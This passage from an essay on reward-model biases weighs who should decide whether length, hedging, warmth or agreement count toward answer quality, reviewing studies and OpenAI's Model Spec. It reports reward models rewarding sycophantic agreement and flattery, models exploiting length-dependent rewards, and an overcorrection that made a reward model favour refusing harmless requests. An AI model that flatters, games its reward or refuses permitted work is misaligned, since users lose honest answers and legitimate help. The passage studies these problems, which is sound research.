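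Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers to every prompt. With the calibration, the picks were significantly worse for two reward models, better for two and about the same for one. The differences were all under two percentage points, although one reward model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other correction, the subtraction method from *One Bias After Another*, improved the picks of four reward models and made those of the fifth clearly worse. The two papers share their lead authors, so the comparison partly tests their own method. They also did not tune the calibration for each reward model, which its inventors suggest practitioners might do.

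### Who supplies the audit data

To subtract a bias, a designer has to estimate how much the reward model depends on the feature, and that estimate can change with the responses in the audit data. Lamparth and colleagues give a simulated example in which the reward for a feature rises faster at higher levels of it. They kept the reward model and the language model fixed and changed only the feature's average level in the audit data. At one average, the designer would estimate that the reward model rewarded the feature, and the correction lowered true reward by 0.10, while at the other the designer would estimate that it penalized the feature, and the correction raised true reward by 0.14.

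They argue that the same thing can happen when one designer uses human judgements and another uses an AI judge. Length corrections fitted to the two sets of judgements could affect sycophancy differently, even if both brought the measured dependence on length to zero. They did not test this with real judges. But earlier research has found that people and AI judges respond differently to length and content, so it would be surprising if the choice of judge never mattered.

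Replacing AI judges with human experts would not settle which judgements to use. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which three psychiatrists used the same written criteria to rate the same responses about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks rather than carelessness. A designer who hired one of them to audit a reward model would adopt that psychiatrist's framework, perhaps without knowing there were others.

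### Biases that are easy to subtract

Strong reward models still have many of the biases that researchers reported years ago. *One Bias After Another* tested five models, four of them near the top of a public leaderboard, and found problems with length, hedging and agreement with the user in all five. It also found two biases that researchers had not described in reward models. The first is position bias, in which the models favoured some places in a list of options over others, with differences of 2% to 28%. The second is a sensitivity to how particular language models write. The reward for a response correlated with how much more likely that response was under one language model than under others. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in either direction, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

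The paper divides these biases by how they respond to its remedy, which subtracts a feature's direction from the reward model's internal numbers. Length, hedging and position responded well. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers removed all three at once. Agreement with the user did not respond well, because the reward models represented it together with information needed to judge responses, such as whether the user was right. The researchers put sensitivity to writing style in the same group.

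How easily a feature can be removed doesn't determine whether it should be. Few people would defend a reward model that rewards agreement with a user who is wrong, yet that bias is among the hardest to remove. Length is among the easiest, although people disagree about whether it matters. A designer who removes whatever is easy to remove will tend to remove contested features and leave the ones that nearly everyone considers harmful.

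When a feature is easy to remove, it is also easy to remove too much of it. Subtracting half or all of the measured direction for stated confidence had made some reward models better at matching confidence to correctness and others worse. When the researchers subtracted one and a half times the measured amount, the correlation between confidence and correctness was close to zero in all five models, ranging from −0.01 to 0.06. In the model that had gained most from full removal, it dropped from 0.39 to 0.01.

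Designers of leading reward models appear to have overcorrected for length. The four newer models in the study were less accurate when the correct solution was verbose, and their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for verbose answers. *One Bias After Another* suggests that this selection caused the lower accuracy. The developers presumably wanted their models to reward correctness regardless of length, but some ended up favoring brevity.

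### Benchmarks that share the designer's verdict

A better benchmark score is often the only evidence that a correction was right. If the benchmark's designers also assumed the feature was superficial, that evidence is circular, because any method that removes the feature will score well whether or not the feature mattered.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) measures its success partly by how weakly a reward model's scores correlate with length. On RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to test whether style affects reward models' scores, an ordinary reward model had a correlation of 0.533. The paper calls this correlation "undesirable" and reports that its own method achieved 0.468, the lowest of those compared. But a reward model that gave no credit for useful facts might have an even lower correlation. The paper also reports that language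 models trained with the corrected reward model did at least as well on tests of reasoning and knowledge. This is better evidence because the right answers on those tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of length, but the tests would not detect the loss of a useful warning or a kind word.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) comes closer to circular evaluation. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the researchers weighted each training pair by its estimated effect on RM-Bench, retrained a reward model, and then evaluated it on the same benchmark. Even so, accuracy on one group of the benchmark's safety questions fell by 44 percentage points. The researchers traced the drop to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Reducing the weight of those pairs made the reward model less biased towards length, but also more likely to favour refusing harmless requests.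 A benchmark with several parts can therefore reveal a side effect that its designers care about, but it can't show that they were wrong to treat length as superficial.

### The cost of leaving a bias alone

Designers accused of imposing their taste can reply that leaving a known bias in place is also a choice. If a reward model gives 0.8 points for detail worth 0.5, developers who do nothing are choosing to train an assistant on an inflated reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a bias as "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against", because a language model can easily change the length of its answers and will do so if the reward depends on length.

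This reply is right that nobody can avoid the decision, and it is strongest when the bias did not come from annotators. The ordinary reward model whose scores correlated with length on RM-Bench had learned from data with no explicit preference for longer answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models also favoured longer answers, although their training data slightly favoured shorter ones. The objection to overruling annotators does not apply in these cases, because the annotators never expressed a preference for longer answers.

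But the reply justifies some correction for the bias, which may be much less than making the reward model ignore the feature. In the data behind *Unlocking the Critic*, longer solutions were less often correct, so part of the relationship between length and score was accurate, and the researchers tried to remove only the rest. The strength of the correction determined whether the remaining dependence on length in the reward made answers longer or shorter during training. Too much correction can therefore distort an assistant's answers, just as too little can.

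Lamparth and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a harmful correction was merely too strong. Developers would repeat the training with, for instance, a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction, and measure true reward each time. If any of these does better than no correction, the full correction was too strong and a weaker one will help. If none does, the feature was probably a useful signal of quality. The test is expensive, and it still depends on somebody's measure of true reward.

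How much caution a designer needs depends on the feature. A stock opening such as "Sure, here is the response:" is almost useless to any reader, so removing its reward can hardly do harm, and keeping the reward would teach an assistant a pointless habit. Detail calls for more caution. If the reward model still favors it too much, the person asking about painkillers might spend a few extra seconds reading, but if the correction goes too far, they might not get the warning about kidney disease.

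## Who should decide, and by what procedure

At present, whoever builds the reward model usually decides whether detail, hedging or warmth counts towards the quality of an answer. There are also arguments for letting annotators, AI judges, experts, users or the public decide. These arguments conflict partly because each fits a different account of what quality is.

### The developer

Developers have a claim to decide because they are responsible for the assistant. They build it, hear the complaints and can withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They usually judge quality by a standard that they write themselves for the assistant's role. OpenAI has published its standard since 2024 as the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version contains instructions on most of the features that designers tend to call superficial (OpenAI, 2025).

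| Feature | What OpenAI asked for | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Long answers for complicated topics and step-by-step advice, short ones for chat and simple facts | An explicit instruction |
| Tone | Courteous and professional, like a colleague rather than a close friend, with some warmth | An instruction, or cues such as a casual greeting |
| Uncertainty | Express doubt whenever it would or should affect what the user does | An instruction, or cues |
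| Agreement | The same facts however the user phrases the question | An explicit instruction |

A model could not learn the first of these rules from a reward model that ignored length. The rule on agreement, however, is a defensible invariance. In August 2026 OpenAI also clarified how its models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises.

On hedging, OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. *One Bias After Another* gives the same ranking without the option of no answer, and neither ranking specifies how much better each outcome is than the next.

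OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped most of the detailed style guidance, and the model is now supposed to adapt its style to what people prefer. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), some stronger defaults remain. For example, a user can ask the model to take a side, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user wants to hear. OpenAI has thus left much of the decision about style to users, but it still sets the rules for when the model should agree with them.

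Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found that OpenAI had cut material on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity. He rejects OpenAI's description of this material as style: "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." OpenAI could reply that "care" is one of its five values and includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Perhaps little will change in practice. But this is the same disagreement about which features are superficial, and OpenAI took a side in it by choosing the word "style".

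Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. If a developer is trying to produce a character that includes kindness, it is hard to treat kindness as a separable matter of style. The two documents are closer on hedging. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should also express uncertainty that matches the evidence, and needless caveats count as a fault.

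The obvious objection to letting AI companies decide is that nobody appointed them and they profit when users like the product. OpenAI partly agrees. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI instead publishes the rules and lets developers and users override most of them. This works well for instructions a model can follow, but less well for a reward model's invariances, because users do not know about them and cannot switch them off.

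### Annotators by majority

Majority voting takes the decision away from the company and counts every annotator equally. It fits the view that quality is whatever people prefer now. For InstructGPT, for example, about 40 contractors supplied the preferences.

How well a majority represents its members varies widely. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) calculated how often each person agreed with the majority's choice. For five annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts, the figure was between 81% and 87%. For eight simulated users, each represented by a different reward model, it ranged from 33% to 93%, which means one user disagreed with the majority about two-thirds of the time.

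Under any majority rule, people will lose some votes, but they lose few where annotators mostly agree, as with the summaries. A person who is in the minority on nearly every question has a stronger complaint, because the reward model will consistently train the assistant to give responses they dislike.

Annotators also choose only between two responses, and nobody asks them whether politeness ought to count. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that such comparisons do not let people separate their own preferences from their view of the public good. Someone might enjoy flattery and still think assistants should not flatter. When PRISM participants described in their own words the values they wanted, just under half asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. People may care about values they did not mention, so these figures do not show opposition to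 any value, but they give designers no majority to appeal to.

### An AI judge

AI judges are cheap and can apply written criteria to millions of responses. They suit the view that quality doesn't depend on the user, because a developer can then write down a standard for them to apply. In Crome, a language model chooses the attributes that count. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method of training on AI feedback, relies instead on a short list of principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote one that has the judge choose the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience", which requires guessing how several billion people would react.

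Language models differ in how they weigh personal preferences against local customs. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) had models choose which to follow in social situations where the two conflicted. At a dinner in India, for instance, custom might require a guest to wait for the host, while the guest would rather eat the food hot. Llama and GPT models chose the preference most often, while Mistral almost always chose the custom, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant had pushed Llama towards preferences and Mistral towards customs.

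These models were choosing what a person should do, not grading answers, but a developer who used one of them to decide how deferential an answer should be could get a different verdict from another. The models could match the majority's choice, but they were poor at reflecting how divided people were. The best correlation with people's uncertainty and spread of responses was only 0.24. An AI judge may therefore fail to detect contested questions, which are the ones it has the weakest claim to decide.

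AI judges have biases, but so do human annotators, and a model's biases are easier to study. A developer can run a judge on thousands of counterfactual pairs overnight, then repeat the test with a different judge. This would show where the judges disagree, but someone else would have to decide which one was right.

### Domain experts

A pharmacist can tell that deleting "some" from the painkiller answer makes it false, but most annotators could not know this from the text. The case for letting experts decide fits accounts that define quality by accuracy or by the user's interests. HealthBench's use of physicians' judgements is a real example of this approach.

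A pharmacist's knowledge of medicines does not give them authority over how a frightened patient would like to be addressed. Experts also disagree, as the three psychiatrists did about responses on mental health. Experts are therefore better suited to a smaller role. They can say which words affect the truth of an answer and, with suitable evidence, what patients tend to do after reading it. If competent experts know the same facts and still disagree, their disagreement is probably about values, and consulting more experts will not settle it.

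### The individual user

The user has a claim to decide because the answer is for them, they know best what they are trying to achieve, and they have to live with the result. This claim can rest on the user's present preferences or on the view that autonomy is among a person's interests. Developers can act on it by conditioning the reward model on the user.

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of fitting reward models to individual users' preferences. A simple one trains a separate model for each user on that user's choices alone. A method that learned individual and shared preferences together did up to 6% better. When users strongly disagreed, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%.

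Two of the three datasets, however, contained simulated users who never contradicted themselves. Real people sometimes do, which limits how much personalisation can improve predictions. If somebody picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, no model can be expected to predict more than 80% of their choices. If a model trained on everybody already predicts 75%, personal data can add at most five percentage points.

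The evidence from real people is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues describe PRISM-X, a 2026 study that re-recruited 530 participants two years after the original PRISM study. In PRISM-X, fine-tuning on one person's preference data gave only marginal gains over fine-tuning on everyone's. Chen and colleagues had also gained almost nothing when they added personal information to a predictive model of their own.

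Asking people what they want helps only if they can answer the question. PRISM participants who placed more importance on a quality, such as creativity, gave higher ratings to answers from models that other people considered strong in it, but not to answers with more of the textual feature the researchers had chosen to represent it. People may know that they want a careful answer without knowing how many hedges it should contain. For length, however, participants' requests did match what they rated highly.

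Personalisation also lowered performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20% in experiments by Dong and colleagues. A reward model that learns what each person likes will learn to reward flattery for people who like it.

OpenAI tries to avoid this by distinguishing what users have asked for from what a model infers about them. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the October 2026 Spec bars models from treating a one-off request as a lasting preference and from letting an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. Under these rules, a user who enjoys praise has not necessarily asked for it. A model may consider what the user would think after learning more, but it should use that prediction as a reason to inform the user and not treat it, in words that Mowshowitz quotes, "as a decision the user has already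 made".

### When a preference conflicts with local custom

The user has a weaker claim to decide when the answer affects somebody else. Borah and colleagues give the example of a user who values honesty and asks whether to correct a coworker in public, in a place where people expect indirect criticism. An assistant that considers only the user's preference will ignore the coworker, who may feel humiliated, while one that considers only the custom will lecture the user about a rule they may already know and reject.

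In tests by Borah and colleagues, changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models allowed personal preferences more often in English-speaking, other Western and Latin American settings, and followed custom more often in most of Asia and the Middle East. The researchers warn that this pattern may reflect stereotypes in the training data rather than facts about those countries.

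They also gave the scenarios to people in five countries. The country in the scenario was the main influence on people's choices too, so the models were not wrong to consider it. But participants agreed least when judging situations in their own culture, perhaps because they knew of exceptions and arguments that outsiders miss. A designer who rewards indirectness for every user in a country would enforce a custom that people there dispute.

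The test is limited because GPT-4o wrote the preferences to conflict with the customs and participants had to choose one side. A good answer could often help with both, for instance by suggesting that the user speak honestly to the coworker in private.

### A public process

People who never use an assistant may still be affected by it, and of the candidate procedures, only a public process gives them a say. This process fits the view that a response's quality depends on the norms of the assistant's role, and that society should settle those norms collectively.

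In 2025 OpenAI published the results of a project it calls collective alignment. About 1,000 people from several countries ranked responses to value-laden prompts and explained their choices, and the company compared the rankings with its Model Spec. It reported broad agreement, changed the Spec in some of the places where people disagreed with it, and declined to change it in others. The prompts were mostly about contested subjects, so the results give little guidance on whether length or hedging should count as superficial.

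Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried something similar in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI system and voted on them, and the researchers trained a model on the resulting principles. Roughly half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other attempt to involve the public in Constitutional AI, and they object that this one included only US citizens.

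People voting on principles can also agree on a word while meaning different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the Global AI Dialogues, in which people from several countries discussed AI in education and broadly agreed that it should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean good output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation. A vote for "appropriate caution" would probably hide similar differences. Showing people counterfactual pairs and asking which differences should affect the score would be more informative, although the question is harder to explain.

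Critics can fairly add that a company gives up no power by consulting the public if it chooses the sample, the questions and the changes to adopt. The same is true of open invitations to comment. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new Spec, and the people who reply will mostly be those who already follow the subject. Defenders can reply that consultation can still expose a mistake, and that publishing the reasons for rejecting a proposal makes the rejection easier to challenge.

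### Choosing which errors to risk

Whoever decides will often have to do so before the evidence is conclusive. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

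Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, pathologists examined slides of rat liver to find out whether dioxin causes cancer. When a slide was borderline, they had to choose between risking a false alarm by reporting a tumour and risking a missed danger by not reporting one, before anybody had tested a hypothesis. A designer who has to label "this is your call" as tone or as content is in much the same position.

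Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a certain kind of hedge gives readers useful information. Training the reward model to ignore the hedge then has a 30% chance of being a mistake, while rewarding it has a 70% chance of teaching the assistant to add hedges that don't inform readers. The table uses invented numbers for the harm from each mistake.

| Setting | Cost of wrongly ignoring | Cost of wrongly rewarding | Expected cost of ignoring | Expected cost of rewarding |
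|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pub quiz | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Question about medicines | 9 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Advice to call an ambulance | 1 | 9 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

The evidence is the same in each row, but the designer should reward the hedge for medicines and ignore it in the other two cases. In general, rewarding is better when the chance that the hedge is useful exceeds

cost of wrongly rewarding / (cost of wrongly rewarding + cost of wrongly ignoring),

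which is 50% for the quiz, 10% for medicines and 90% for the ambulance.

The two errors also differ in how easily a developer can see them. Users complain about needless caveats, but a user whose assistant has dropped a justified hedge does not know there was any doubt, and may never connect a later problem with the answer. A developer who judges the two errors by complaints will therefore tend to treat too many hedges as superficial.

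In 1956, Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner's argument, saying that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A reward model's designer cannot fully do this, because training produces an assistant that either hedges or doesn't. But the designer can publish how likely they thought it was that a feature is superficial and how harmful they assumed a mistake would be, and for some features they can let others choose the final setting.

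Different people are suited to estimating the probability of an error and judging how bad it would be. A pharmacist can judge whether the doubt about the painkiller is real. Patients are better placed to say how much they mind an extra caveat and how much they fear missing a warning, since they, unlike a contractor comparing two answers, have to live with both. This is a reason to divide the decision rather than give it all to one group, with the developer responsible for combining the parts and answering for the result.

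### Procedures that allow correction

The easiest improvement would be for developers to publish a list of the features their reward models ignore, with a definition of each, the reason for ignoring it, and some counterfactual pairs. The pairs would show readers what each label covers. Ignoring "tone" sounds harmless, for example, but readers might object if they saw that "this is your call" counted as tone.

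The best evidence for disclosure is indirect and comes from model specs. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* argues that when a developer publishes its intentions, outsiders know what to try to change. Mowshowitz could object to the loss of kindness because both versions of the Spec were public. Published standards also allow tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Spec. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents with little independent guidance on how to write them.

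A spec alone is not enough, because it describes intended behaviour and not how training produces it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its own spec. A developer could sincerely ask in its spec for models to express honest doubt while a length penalty in training discouraged hedges, and readers of the spec would have no way to know.

Developers can also test a correction on the groups it is likely to affect, because an average can hide serious harm. If a correction improves answers by one point for 90% of users and makes them five points worse for the other 10%, the average still rises by 0.4. The tests of reward models on African American English found a loss of accuracy that ordinary benchmarks had missed, which is good evidence that such tests detect problems. There is less evidence about how to choose the groups. Participants in *Whose Norms?* disagreed most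 about their own cultures, so two or three people cannot represent a group.

Another option is to make an invariance conditional on context, so that the reward model has to give both versions of a response the same score only for certain prompts. It could ignore warmth in answers about spreadsheet formulas, for example, but not in answers to someone who is grieving. OpenAI's 2025 rule on length is conditional in this way, though it instructs a language model rather than constraining a reward model. The experiments on hedging also support the idea, because the most useful reward models responded to hedges differently depending on whether they could identify the right answer. The weakness is that somebody has to recognise the context, and a patient who does not mention having kidney disease looks like any other patient.

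Finally, developers can keep a contested feature as a separate score with an adjustable weight:

total reward = quality score + weight × feature score.

A weight of zero ignores the feature, a positive weight rewards it and a negative weight penalises it. ODIN learns a separate score for length but discards it. Keeping that score would leave the judgement about length visible and easy to reverse. The developer would have to train the language model with many different weights so that it could later follow a user's setting. ODIN's results suggest that scoring length separately is feasible, and ChatGPT's warmth settings show that a company can offer users such a choice, but neither is evidence that users get better answers.

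An adjustable weight works for length and warmth, where people's tastes differ, but not for hedging. A weight on hedging has the same fault as any fixed bonus or penalty for confidence, and a user who dislikes uncertainty could turn hedging down and remove the only sign that an answer might be wrong.
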